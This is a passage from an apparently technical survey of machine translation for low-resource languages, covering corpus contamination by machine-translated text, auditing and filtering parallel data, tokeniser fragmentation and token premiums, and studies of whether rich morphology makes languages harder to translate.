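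The evidence is indirect because nobody labelled any pages as machine-translated. The quality scores cover only English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so the conclusion for smaller languages rests on how many translations each sentence has. The crawls date from 2017 to 2020, before chatbots were widely used. The study covers 90 of the most common languages on the web, so the pattern may not hold for smaller languages that translation services don't support. Thompson and colleagues note that a crawler that follows links between versions of a page will overrepresent translations.

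Small editions of Wikipedia, a source that developers have long trusted, have the same problem. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier findings that some editions contain machine-translated text that native speakers can't understand. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*. Software also created most of the content in some large editions. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) mentions millions of automatically created pages in Cebuano and Swedish.

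In September 2025 the Wikimedia Language Committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia because of the poor quality of its articles. Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the edition in twenty years. The committee member who explained the decision in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) wrote that most articles were short or unintelligible and that machine translators had often produced nonsense. One administrator with academic knowledge of Greenlandic had been deleting the nonsense.

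Machine-translated text can end up in the training data of later translation systems. A weak system produces bad Greenlandic, someone publishes it, a crawler collects it under the label "Greenlandic", and the next system is trained on it. The smaller the language, the less human writing there is to outweigh the errors. Alignment software makes the problem worse. Thompson and colleagues found that LASER rated machine translations about 2.8 points closer to their sources than human ones on average, so keeping the best-matching pairs favours machine output. These studies measured how much bad text there is, not its effect on a new system, so it is unknown how much quality a system loses in one round of this.

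Machine-translated training text can also help. Gritta and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate large amounts of text into and out of 19 African languages, filtered the result, and trained small models on it together with other data. On FLORES sentences, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.607 on SSA-COMET, a learned metric for African languages, compared with 0.594 for the larger NLLB model that produced the translations. They knew which system had produced the translations and could remove the worst ones. People who collect training text from the web usually don't know which system translated a page, and many of those translations come from much weaker systems.

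### Auditing a corpus by hand

A program can check the whole corpus for duplicates and for pairs whose source and target sentences are identical, without help from a speaker of the language. This check should come first because copies can harm translation quality. The auditor then draws 100 pairs at random from the entire file, because neighbouring lines often come from the same website and share its faults. A speaker of the language sorts these pairs into categories, as in the invented tally below.

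| Judgement | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Correct, full sentences | 52 |
| Correct, but boilerplate or single words | 18 |
| Not translations of each other | 16 |
| Wrong language | 9 |
| Not language | 5 |

Thirty pairs are bad. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p as the bad share and n as the sample size, is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 · √(0.30 · 0.70 / 100) = 0.30 ± 0.09

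so the true share of bad pairs is probably between 21% and 39%. If the corpus has 35,000 pairs, between about 21,000 and 28,000 are usable. That is precise enough for most decisions. Losing 30% of a corpus costs about half a doubling of data, while losing 95%, as in the Javanese part of CCAligned, costs more than four. To halve the margin, the speaker has to sort 400 pairs. Two corpora with 30 and 40 bad pairs per hundred are too close to rank.

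The formula is unreliable when bad pairs are rare. If a sample contains none, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a sample of 100 from a corpus with 3% bad pairs would contain none about one time in twenty. Measuring rare faults therefore requires a larger sample or an automatic count.

It helps to add two columns that Kreutzer and colleagues did not use. One marks text that is in the right language but sounds unnatural, which often means it was machine translated. The other records the kind of text. If 80 of the 100 pairs are scripture, the corpus may be clean and still useless for hospital translation.

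An audit is still worth doing when no speaker of the language is available. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the judgments of people who knew a language with those of people who didn't, and the two groups agreed on whether a line was correct 79% of the time for CCAligned. Agreement was 96% for Bambara but only 64% for Turkish, so people who don't know the language can spot junk but are poor at judging plausible translations.

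### Why automatic filters are weakest for small languages

Nobody can read a hundred million sentence pairs, so developers use software to sort them, but this software is short of data for the same languages as the translation systems. Kocmi tested the popular language identifier langid.py on short texts. It was right 91% of the time on the languages that all three programs in the test covered, but only 57% over all 131 languages. Kreutzer and colleagues tried a stronger identifier on the worst parts of CCAligned. The correct share rose from 8% to 80% for Lingala and from 2% to 33% for Oromo, but the filter also discarded half the good sentences. It left about 3,000 lines of Lingala and 1,000 of Oromo, probably too few to train on.

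Quality estimators are learned metrics that score a translation without a reference, and they have become the main filter for parallel text. They inherit the blind spots already described for Fongbe. Gritta and colleagues provide the most detailed test of them on African languages. They combined three estimators, SSA-COMET, AfriCOMET and MetricX, after putting each on a common scale:

z = s · 0.6745 · (x − median) / MAD

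Here x is the estimator's score for a pair. The median comes from the scores of about 352,000 human-translated pairs and is calculated separately for each translation direction. MAD is the median distance of those scores from their median, and the constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations. For MetricX, s is −1 because its low scores are good. A pair with z = 0 scores like a typical human translation. The filter uses the average of the three z values.

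A model trained on 1.76 billion tokens, filtered from 427 million raw pairs in open repositories, scored 0.530 on SSA-COMET, against 0.528 for a model trained on all 44.93 billion tokens. By this measure, 96% of the text was unnecessary, but SSA-COMET had also helped to choose the filtered text. A second experiment shows why this matters. The researchers used each estimator to select 2 million pairs per language from machine-translated text, then compared each resulting model with one trained on a random selection.

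| Filter | Gain on SSA-COMET | Gain on MetricX | Gain on chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | +4.9% | +5.8% | +1.2% |
| AfriCOMET | +3.0% | +4.5% | 0% |
| MetricX | +2.3% | +13.3% | −0.2% |
| All three combined | +4.3% | +9.6% | +0.7% |

Filtering with MetricX appears to help a lot when MetricX also measures the result, but not when chrF++ does. Either chrF++ misses real improvements in meaning, or the filters partly select for high metric scores rather than better translations. To address the concern about circularity, Gritta and colleagues show that chrF++ ranks whole systems almost exactly as SSA-COMET does, and that two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also rank the Gritta model above two strong competitors. This is good evidence that the finished models are better, but much weaker evidence that the filter kept the right sentences, because the models differ in many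 other ways.

The common scale doesn't solve this either. It shifts and stretches each estimator's scores but leaves their order unchanged, so an estimator that can't distinguish good Wolof from bad still can't afterward.

Gritta and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, which is that the estimators were trained on only some of the languages they filtered, and the effect on the others is unknown. The estimators score the filtered text about as high as human translation, but models trained on it still appear to translate African languages less well than European and Asian ones. The researchers say that only expert human annotators can find out why, by checking each step from the estimators' training data to the final evaluation. For a language the estimators weren't trained on, a developer can at least have a speaker sort 100 of the pairs the filter kept and 100 it rejected into good and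 bad. If the share of bad pairs is about the same in both groups, the filter is making the corpus smaller without improving it.

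## Checking how words are cut into tokens

If a language has many word forms, even a large, clean corpus can contain few examples of each one. Cutting words into tokens should help, because a rare form often consists of common pieces. How much it helps depends on where the tokeniser cuts words and how much of its vocabulary suits the language.

### Many forms, few examples of each

A Turkish noun has two numbers (singular and plural), seven possessive options (six endings, such as those for "my" and "your", or none) and six cases, which mark roles such as "in" and "from". That gives 2 × 7 × 6 = 84 combinations. An English noun has two forms, if we ignore the possessive *'s*. If a noun appears 840 times in a corpus, each form occurs 420 times on average in English and 10 times in Turkish.

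Most Turkish forms would be rarer than that, because a few forms are very common. If their frequencies followed Zipf's law, the most common form would occur about 168 times and 51 of the 84 would occur fewer than five times. The number of distinct words is slightly below 84 because a few combinations share a spelling. For example, *evleri* can mean "his houses" or "their house". Tamil words have many more forms. *Improving the Performance of Neural Machine Translation Involving Morphologically Rich Languages* (Hans and Milton, 2016) gives about 5,000 forms for a Tamil noun and at least 30,000 for a Tamil verb.

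In real text, too, a distinct word occurs less often in Turkish than in English. Acı and colleagues (2025), in *Morphological and structural complexity analysis of low-resource English-Turkish language pair*, counted the words in 473,035 sentence pairs. The English side has 3.9 million words, 20,591 of them distinct, so each distinct word occurs 191 times on average. The Turkish side has 3.0 million words, 92,199 of them distinct, so each occurs 32 times on average.

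Early neural systems stored a fixed list of whole words and replaced every other word with an "unknown" marker. *An Evaluation of Two Vocabulary Reduction Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Ataman and Federico, 2018) used Turkish training text with about 171,000 distinct words and systems with room for 30,000 entries. A system that used whole words would therefore have replaced more than four in five of those distinct words with the marker.

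### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Ataman and Federico trace BPE to a 1994 data-compression method, which Sennrich and two colleagues adapted for translation in 2016. The software first splits every word into characters. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring pieces, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. The usual version never joins pieces from different words.

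An invented corpus of eleven Turkish words contains *evim* ("my house") four times, *evin* ("your house") three times, *evde* ("in the house") twice and *elim* ("my hand") twice.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | e·v·i·m, e·v·i·n, e·v·d·e, e·l·i·m |
| 1 | e + v | 9 | ev·i·m, ev·i·n, ev·d·e, e·l·i·m |
| 2 | ev + i | 7 | evi·m, evi·n, ev·d·e, e·l·i·m |
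| 3 | evi + m | 4 | evim, evi·n, ev·d·e, e·l·i·m |

The first merge produces the stem *ev*, "house". The second joins *ev* to *i*, the first letter of two different suffixes. The runner-up, i + m, with a count of 6, would have produced the suffix *-im*, "my". After three merges, "house" is spread over the tokens *evim*, *evi* and *ev*, which occur four, three and two times, and the network has to learn separately that each refers to a house. *Evi* is also a Turkish word meaning "his or her house". The suffix *-im* occurs in six of the eleven words but has no token.

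Suppose the system now has to translate *elin* ("your hand"), which is not in the corpus. The tokeniser splits it into four single letters. Splitting it at the morphemes would have given *el* and *-in*, both of which occurred in training.

BPE can find morphemes because common suffixes are also common letter sequences, but the result depends on which words the sample contains. If *elim* had occurred two more times, the pair i + m would have had a count of 8 and *-im* would have become a token at the second merge. Some words also have no good place to cut. The one-letter ending of Spanish *habló* can't be divided, and Arabic puts vowels between the consonants of a root, so the letters of one morpheme aren't next to each other.

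### One vocabulary for many languages

A multilingual model normally has a single vocabulary, and BPE builds it by merging the most frequent pairs in the whole sample first. Suppose English makes up 95% of the sample and Yoruba 0.01%. A pair that occurs once in every 100,000 positions of the English text is about as frequent in the sample as a pair that occurs once in every ten positions of the Yoruba text. As a result, fairly rare English words get their own tokens while common Yoruba words stay split into pieces.

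Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. They also report that the tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint", a string left over from web pages, but splits the everyday Arabic word for "why" into single letters.

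Most current tokenisers start from bytes instead of characters, so they can encode any script, including ones missing from the sample, but a letter stored in three bytes can take three tokens. In Shan, a language of Myanmar, one word for "you" consists of a consonant and three diacritics. Petrov and colleagues report that the tokeniser of the original GPT-4 split it into nine tokens. The same tokeniser used one token for English "you".

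A tokeniser can cut text in a language into fewer tokens if even a modest share of its training sample is in that language. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) trained tokenisers with 50,000 entries on 48 megabytes of parliamentary text and varied only the proportion of French. Without any French in the sample, a French text took about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English equivalent. With 25% French, it took 1.17 times as many. Going from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. However, the experiment had only two languages, and when a vocabulary has to cover several hundred, they can't each make up a quarter of the sample.

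### How many tokens the same text takes

The ratio in that experiment is the token premium, the number of tokens in a translated text divided by the number in the English version. It is calculated like the byte premium but changes with the tokeniser. On 2,000 FLORES sentences, Petrov and colleagues measured token premiums for the original GPT-4 of 1.48 for Portuguese, 2.45 for Vietnamese, 11.70 for Burmese and 15.05 for Shan.

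Serval repeated the measurement in September 2026 with newer tokenisers and 1,997 news sentences. The columns below are labelled with the companies or models that use each tokeniser.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5 family) | Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 1.89 | 1.54 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
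| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

Serval's company is developing its own tokeniser, but anyone can repeat these counts using only public files. The median language has a premium of 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokeniser.

Complex words don't seem to cause the worst fragmentation in the table. Basque is strongly agglutinative, yet its premium stays below 2, while Khmer, which builds most words from one morpheme, has the highest premium in every column. Khmer script is rare in training samples, takes three bytes per letter and has no spaces between words. The developer's choices matter too, since Hindi needs more than three times as many tokens relative to English in Qwen3 as in Gemma 3.

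The premium is measured against English in the same tokeniser, so a tokeniser can have a low premium and still use many tokens. Anthropic's current tokeniser used about 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. Its French premium of 1.45 is in the middle of the range, but it used far more tokens for French than any of the others.

Some studies count tokens per word instead. *The African Language Tax* (2026) cites a range among European languages from 1.2 for English to 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. This measure makes languages with long words look badly tokenised even if every cut is sensible. Arnett, Chang and colleagues reject it for that reason in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025), citing a single Inuktitut word that means "They wanted to catch a walrus".

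In their own study, they tested whether the shared vocabulary is the whole explanation by training about 7,000 tokenisers, each for one of 97 languages, with 300 megabytes of text per language and matching vocabulary sizes. Large differences between languages remained. In case unsuitable training text was the cause, they retrained the tokenisers of seven badly affected languages, including Khmer, Burmese and Maltese, on text translated to or from English. This made no meaningful difference. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar result in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, using parallel text in a range of scripts and testing vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries.

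Choosing a separate vocabulary size for each language helped Arnett and colleagues, as did letting merges run across spaces, since languages differ in how many spaces they use to express the same content. Giving every language the same larger vocabulary was not enough.

### What the extra tokens cost

Most providers charge by the token, so languages that need more tokens cost more to process. With the OpenAI tokeniser of 2023, Ahia and colleagues estimated that many Indian languages in non-Latin scripts cost close to five times as much as English for the same content. The model could take in 4,096 tokens at a time, and most of their Telugu and Amharic news articles left no room for even one worked example. Context windows are now far larger and some tokenisers much better, but languages that need more tokens still fit proportionally less text in the window. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*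 (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compared 120 short pieces of programming tuition in six languages. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the Yoruba versions took 2.37 times as many tokens as the English, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much Yoruba text as 54,000 tokens would hold in English.

Yoruba uses Latin letters with tone marks and dots below the vowels, which probably split its words into more tokens. The Yoruba texts were machine translated, so 2.37 is a rough figure. Bengali speakers checked the Bengali texts, which had a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o and 4.50 with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that a school could run offline. A free model can therefore need about three times as many tokens as a paid one.

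Some price lists increase the cost difference between languages. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the input is below 200,000 tokens, and $4 above that. Serval simulated a long task in which each turn adds 5,000 tokens' worth of English and the software resends the whole history. If French needs 1.41 times as many tokens as English, the French version passes the threshold at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French request costs 2.8 times as much as the English one.

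Splitting text into more tokens also slows translation, because a decoder writes one token per step. It gives the decoder more chances to make a mistake, too. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 20-token sentence would have no errors 82% of the time, and a 120-token sentence 30% of the time. The real effect must be smaller, since the last byte of a Khmer letter is nearly certain once the network has written the others. This is a possible mechanism, and only a translation test can show how large its effect is.

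### Does fragmentation go with worse translation?

The token-dynamics study by Qian and Scherrer looked for the connection in finished models. Their measure, the token activation rate (TAR), is the share of a model's vocabulary that a sample of text uses:

TAR = distinct tokens in the sample / tokens in the vocabulary

In one small Qwen3 model, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 vocabulary entries, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly every model. For each language pair, the researchers compared the sum of the source and target languages' rates with the COMET score. The correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 across systems and was statistically significant for all but one.

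This evidence about tokenisation is weaker than it looks, because a language with little training text usually gets few tokens of its own and the model also gets little practice in it. Qian and Scherrer propose TAR as a stand-in for the amount of training data. In two models with a published language mix, the rank correlation between TAR and the languages' actual shares of the training data was 0.77 and 0.67, over ten languages each. COMET scores can also shift when COMET's own tokeniser splits a language's words into many pieces. The paper explicitly reports a correlation, not a cause.

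It also found that reasoning models wrote more before translating into low-TAR languages, which may compensate for the missing tokens. The extra reasoning was associated with larger COMET gains for two Qwen models but worse results for DeepSeek-V3.2.

*The Token Tax* (2025) also does not clearly separate the effect of segmentation from the effect of data. It covers 16 African languages and 10 models, on tasks other than translation. Tokens per word explained up to 52% of the differences in accuracy in some cases and little in others, and the relationship was statistically significant in only about half of the analyses. Separating the two effects requires changing the segmentation while keeping the text the same.

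### Cutting at morphemes

Ataman and Federico compared two ways of cutting words into tokens, BPE and linguistically motivated vocabulary reduction (LMVR), for translation between English and five other languages in both directions. They trained recurrent networks, an older design, on 118,000 to 239,000 sentence pairs from TED talks.

LMVR learns morphemes from raw text, without a dictionary. It estimates how likely each piece is to be a prefix, stem or suffix and which kinds of piece follow one another, then looks for the set of pieces M that makes this quantity as large as possible for the corpus D:

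log P(D | M) + α · log P(M)

The first term rewards pieces that explain the words well, and the second rewards a small, simple set. The weight α is the number of distinct words divided by the target vocabulary size. For Turkish it would be 171,000 / 30,000 = 5.7, which pushes the method towards fewer, shorter pieces. All BLEU scores in the table use BPE on the English side.

| Language | Into English, BPE | Into English, LMVR | From English, BPE | From English, LMVR |
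|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 21.28 | 22.83 | 11.31 | 12.53 |
| Arabic | 29.59 | 30.67 | 17.91 | 18.95 |
| Czech | 28.21 | 29.20 | 19.09 | 19.98 |
| German | 32.57 | 32.53 | 27.24 | 27.38 |
| Italian | 32.50 | 32.21 | 28.28 | 28.30 |

LMVR helped in both directions for the three languages with the most varied word forms, and made no clear difference for German and Italian. Most of the benefit for Turkish came from cutting words up at all. The Turkish–English system that stored whole words scored 17.58. BPE added 3.7 points to that, and LMVR added another 1.55.

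LMVR's advantage may not come entirely from its use of morphemes. BPE with 30,000 merges left sentences close to their original length, while LMVR split them into much smaller pieces. Sennrich and Zhang later showed that a much smaller BPE vocabulary could raise scores sharply when training text is scarce. A fairer test would have included BPE with a vocabulary of a few thousand entries.

An earlier study by Hans and Milton found a larger effect. They split Tamil words into morphemes, which reduced the number of distinct Tamil units in their corpus from 340,325 to 41,906. BLEU for English–Tamil rose from 4.84 to 12.62. But the new system's output was in morphemes, so each sentence had more units to match, and they warn that this may make the score unreliable. They therefore added human ratings.

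### Enlarging the vocabulary

A small vocabulary suits a small corpus for one language pair, but a model for hundreds of languages needs a larger one, because otherwise most of the languages have hardly any tokens of their own. Alastruey and colleagues started from the 128,000-entry vocabulary of LLaMA 3, which officially supports eight languages, and continued the BPE merges until it had 256,000 entries. They gave the 126 largest languages equal weight in the text used to learn the merges, and repeated text from the others up to 100 times, so that the new entries would not all go to the largest languages.

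The project's developers also changed the rule that splits text into words before merging starts. If the rule doesn't recognise a diacritic as part of a word, it splits the word there. Merges can't cross that break, so a larger vocabulary doesn't fix the problem. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which describes the project's tokenisers, found that for several languages this rule was a bigger obstacle than the vocabulary.

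The average FLORES+ sentence shrank from 80.7 tokens to 44.8 across 212 languages. To measure the effect on translation, the team trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with each tokeniser, and scored their translations with chrF++.

| Languages | From English, old | From English, new | Into English, old | Into English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 39.0 | 41.2 | 54.1 | 54.8 |
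| Medium-resource | 17.0 | 23.2 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| Low-resource | 12.2 | 16.7 | 31.0 | 33.6 |
| Very low-resource | 12.7 | 15.5 | 31.5 | 33.1 |

Every group improved, and translation out of English improved most, as expected if the model had trouble spelling out words. Larger models might gain less because they have more capacity to put word fragments back together.

A bigger vocabulary takes more computation, because the network must compute a probability for every entry at each step. If the vocabulary size is fixed, tokens for one language leave less room for others. Serval's tokeniser for French, with the same number of entries as Mistral's, used 11.5% fewer tokens than Mistral's on French but about 30% more on Spanish and 38% more on German. Adding tokens to a finished tokeniser can also help less than expected. In a simple trial, 24,269 extra French tokens lowered Qwen3's French premium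 only from 1.56 to 1.43.

### Characters and bytes

A model can also do without a learned vocabulary. Google's ByT5 reads and writes bytes, and Google's CANINE reads characters. Neither cuts words in misleading places or depends on how often a language occurred in a sample. But with both, the same text is still longer in some languages than in others. Petrov and colleagues found premiums from 0.87 for Cantonese to 3.94 for Shan with ByT5, so the worst case falls from 15 to about 4. Their premium for Burmese is 3.51, well below the 5.10 given earlier for bytes, which came from different text. With characters, Shan's premium is 1.42, and text in the Chinese languages is about a third as long as in English.

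Byte models make token counts more equal across languages partly by making English longer, since a five-letter word takes five tokens instead of one. Sequences several times as long are slow to train on and to generate. Arnett and colleagues describe two attempts to shorten them. MYTE gives short byte codes to common morphemes, which requires a list of morphemes for each language, and MAGNET trains a separate component for each script to group the bytes. Both methods also make sequence lengths more even across languages.

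Cutting text into fewer tokens doesn't guarantee better output, though. Arnett and colleagues cite several studies in which models did better when their tokenisers compressed text more, but also a careful experiment on English in which compression made no difference.

### How much of the gap is left

In experiments that held the text constant, better tokenisers closed only a small part of the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages. In Ataman and Federico's results, Turkish into English scored 11.2 BLEU points lower than Italian into English with BPE. Using LMVR for the Turkish closed about a seventh of that gap, though this comparison is rough because the test talks differed. In the Omnilingual MT experiment, low-resource languages scored 23.1 chrF++ points lower than high-resource ones into English with the old tokeniser and 21.2 points lower with the new one.

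Cutting words into morphemes helps little in analytic languages, whose words have few morphemes. Even if Fon had a token for every common word, its translation system would still have only 35,000 sentence pairs to learn from. In Turkish or Tamil, good cuts let a system apply what it learns from one form of a stem to the others, but they can't teach it stems that are missing from the corpus.

A few checks can show whether the tokeniser is a likely cause of bad translations. An evaluator can run 100 translated sentences and their English versions through it and compute the premium. A speaker of the language can then mark the morphemes in 50 common words and compare them with the tokeniser's cuts. For accented text, it is worth testing both ways Unicode can store an accented letter, as one character or as a letter plus separate marks, because they may produce different tokens. A premium of 6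 in a language whose words are split into single bytes points to a defect in the tokeniser. If the premium is 1.6 and most cuts look sensible, the main cause of bad translations is probably something else.

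## Testing whether morphology makes a language harder to translate

If a language still translates badly after the developers have checked its data and its tokens, the structure of its words may be the cause. That is hard to establish, because languages with complex words often have only a small amount of poor-quality text. Martinus and Abbott (2019), in *A Focus on Neural Machine Translation for African Languages*, trained networks of the same design to translate English government documents into five South African languages. Their isiZulu system scored 3.33 BLEU, which they attributed to the complexity of isiZulu words and the very small size and poor quality of the corpus.

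| Target language | Training sentences | Words per English word | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 18,709 | 0.74 | 3.33 |
| Northern Sotho | 21,543 | 1.27 | 24.16 |
| Afrikaans | 37,219 | 0.97 | 35.26 |
| Setswana | 86,706 | 1.24 | 28.07 |
| Xitsonga | 135,510 | 1.18 | 49.74 |

All of these languages except Afrikaans are agglutinative. Northern Sotho had only 15% more sentences than isiZulu but scored seven times as high, so neither agglutination nor corpus size can fully explain the gap. Spelling may explain part of it, because isiZulu attaches grammatical markers to the stem, while Northern Sotho writes many of them as separate words. A Northern Sotho system can therefore get partial credit from BLEU where an isiZulu system gets none.

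The isiZulu corpus also contained mismatched pairs, such as the English heading "Auctions" with a sentence about consumers' rights. At least one such pair was in the test set, where even a perfect translation would have scored close to zero. Google Translate scored 41.18 on the Afrikaans test and 7.54 on the isiZulu one, so the isiZulu test itself may partly explain the low scores.

### What a controlled test holds equal

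To isolate the effect of word structure, an experiment has to use the same content, the same amount of data and the same model for every language. Researchers usually keep the content the same by using a corpus in which every sentence exists in every language. Each language then also has the same amount of data, counted in sentences. Word and token counts would differ because they depend on how a language builds its words.

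Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, list six factors that researchers have to control. Two of them are the tokeniser's algorithm and the size of its vocabulary relative to the amount of text. Even when researchers use the same model for every language, a single vocabulary size may suit some languages better than others. The other four factors are the choice of languages, any grouping of them into types, the kind of text, and the measure of performance.

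Ploeger, Bjerva and colleagues (2025) add in *A Cross-Lingual Perspective on Neural Machine Translation Difficulty* that each language should be the original language of an equal share of the sentences, since translated text differs from text originally written in that language. They also want tests to include language pairs without English.

Few texts meet these conditions. Most researchers use the proceedings of the European Parliament, whose languages are nearly all Indo-European, or the Bible, which exists in far more languages but is short and unlike most modern writing.

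### An early test on phrase-based systems

Birch, Osborne and Koehn (2008), in *Predicting Success in Machine Translation*, trained phrase-based systems for all 110 directions between 11 languages of the European Parliament, with up to 44 million words per language. They used vocabulary size as a stand-in for morphology. English had about 89,000 distinct words and Finnish about 511,000. They measured how closely two languages are related by the share of 200 basic meanings for which both use words of common origin. Their third measure was the amount of reordering:

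reordering = words in the blocks that swap places / words in the sentence

Swapping a block of three words with a neighbouring block of two in a ten-word sentence gives a reordering score of 0.5. The average score was 0.20 for Portuguese–Spanish and 0.64 for German–French. Birch and colleagues then tested how much of the variation in BLEU each factor explained on its own.

| Factor | All languages | Without Finnish |
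|---|---|---|
| Target vocabulary size | 38.8% | 21.9% |
| Reordering | 38.4% | 33.2% |
| Relatedness | 36.6% | 18.8% |
| Source vocabulary size | 4.5% | 0.7% (not significant) |

These shares overlap, so they don't add up. A model that combined the first three factors explained 75% of the variation.

Some of the 38.8% for target vocabulary probably comes from the scoring, because BLEU tends to be lower for languages that pack a lot of information into one word. The source-side result is less affected, because the study paired each source language with the same range of targets. That result suggests that complex source words did almost no harm to systems trained on tens of millions of words. Birch and colleagues expected that such words might matter in smaller corpora.

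### Three studies of language models

A translation decoder has to predict text in the target language, a simpler task than translating into it. Researchers have therefore used language models to look for differences in difficulty between languages.

Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, tested neural language models on the parliamentary proceedings in 21 languages. The models predicted one character at a time, so no tokeniser could cut words badly. To compare languages, they divided the number of bits needed to encode a text by the number of characters in its English version. Dividing by the text's own characters would have been unfair, because spelling conventions differ. The German word *Putsch* is spelled *puč* in Czech, for example, and the extra letters make German look easier per letter. To measure morphology, they counted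 the inflectional categories each language distinguishes, such as the English third person singular.

| Language | Inflectional categories | Bits per English character | Same, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| French | 30 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| German | 38 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Slovenian | 100 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Czech | 195 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Finnish | 198 | 1.05 | 0.79 |

Across all 21 languages, the rank correlation between the number of categories and the number of bits needed to encode the text was 0.59. When the researchers replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation fell to −0.13, which is not significantly different from zero. They concluded that inflection was the main cause of the differences.

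The second step is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing endings also removes content. In Turkish, the same procedure would reduce *evlerimizde* ("in our houses") to *ev* ("house"), while the English phrase would become "in our house". A language that expresses a lot through endings then has less left to predict, which may be why Finnish without endings needed fewer bits than English. German is also an awkward case, since it has few inflectional categories but needed nearly as many bits as Finnish. Cotterell and colleagues left open whether endings carry information that no model could predict or whether their models had failed to learn the patterns.

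A year later, largely the same team could not reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, added Bible translations, which brought the total to 69 languages from 13 families. They estimated the difficulty of each language with the formula

y = n · exp(d) · exp(ε)

where y is the number of bits that a sentence costs in one language, n is the amount of content that all its translations share, d is the difficulty of the language, and ε is noise. A language with d = 0.1 costs about 11% more bits than one with d = 0 for the same content.

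In the new study, the count of inflectional categories no longer predicted difficulty, and neither did a range of other grammatical features. The number of distinct words in the corpus predicted difficulty for models that used BPE, and the length of the text in characters predicted it for models that used characters. The study had more languages, better models and a different way of estimating difficulty, so it is unclear which change made the earlier result disappear.

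In *Morphology Matters*, Park, Steimel and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the disagreement with 145 Bible translations in 92 languages. They took 12 morphological features from the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database that linguists compile from grammars, and filled many of its gaps by hand. By their account, Mielke and colleagues had used only two features from the atlas: whether a language prefers prefixes or suffixes, and the order of subject, object and verb. Neither gives much information about how complex the words are.

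With BPE, several morphological measures were associated with higher surprisal per verse, meaning the text was harder for the model to predict. Park and colleagues then tried other ways of splitting words. For example, BPE left the Turkish word *öldürdü* ("killed") whole, while a hand-built morphological analyser split it into *öl-dür-dü* (die + cause + past). Morfessor, a program that looks for morphemes in raw text, weakened the effect of morphology in more languages than BPE did, and the hand-built analysers did best in the languages that had them.

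This suggests that part of the effect depends on the tokeniser, but studies disagree on how much a program like Morfessor helps. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of ten languages in which BPE always beat Morfessor, though hand-made analyses beat both by a wide margin. The training set had only 16,926 verses, so the experiment shows the effect of morphology when text is scarce, as it is for most languages but not for Finnish or Turkish.

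### The type/token ratio

The number of distinct words predicted difficulty in both Bible studies, although one team called it a simple statistic and the other a measure of morphology. Its usual form is the type/token ratio (TTR):

TTR = distinct words / total words

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct word forms divided by the number of tokens, which here means running words, not pieces of words. A high ratio means that each word form is rare on average. In the English–Turkish corpus that Acı and colleagues counted, the ratio is 0.005 for English and 0.031 for Turkish, about six times as high. Computing it requires no linguist or annotated data, and Park and colleagues cite a comparison of 519 languages in which it agreed well with measures that experts had made by hand.

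The ratio depends on more than morphology. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep repeating, so it is only comparable between texts of equal length. A common fix is to average it over a moving window of, say, 500 words. Rare names, spelling variants and text in the wrong language raise it. It also depends on where a language puts its spaces, so isiZulu will have a higher ratio than Northern Sotho partly because of spelling.

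The ratio also does not show whether new forms are predictable. Poelman and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the alphabet. Every item is new, so the ratio is at its maximum, yet a model could learn to reproduce the list without error. Regular Turkish endings also create new forms that are predictable, though less so.

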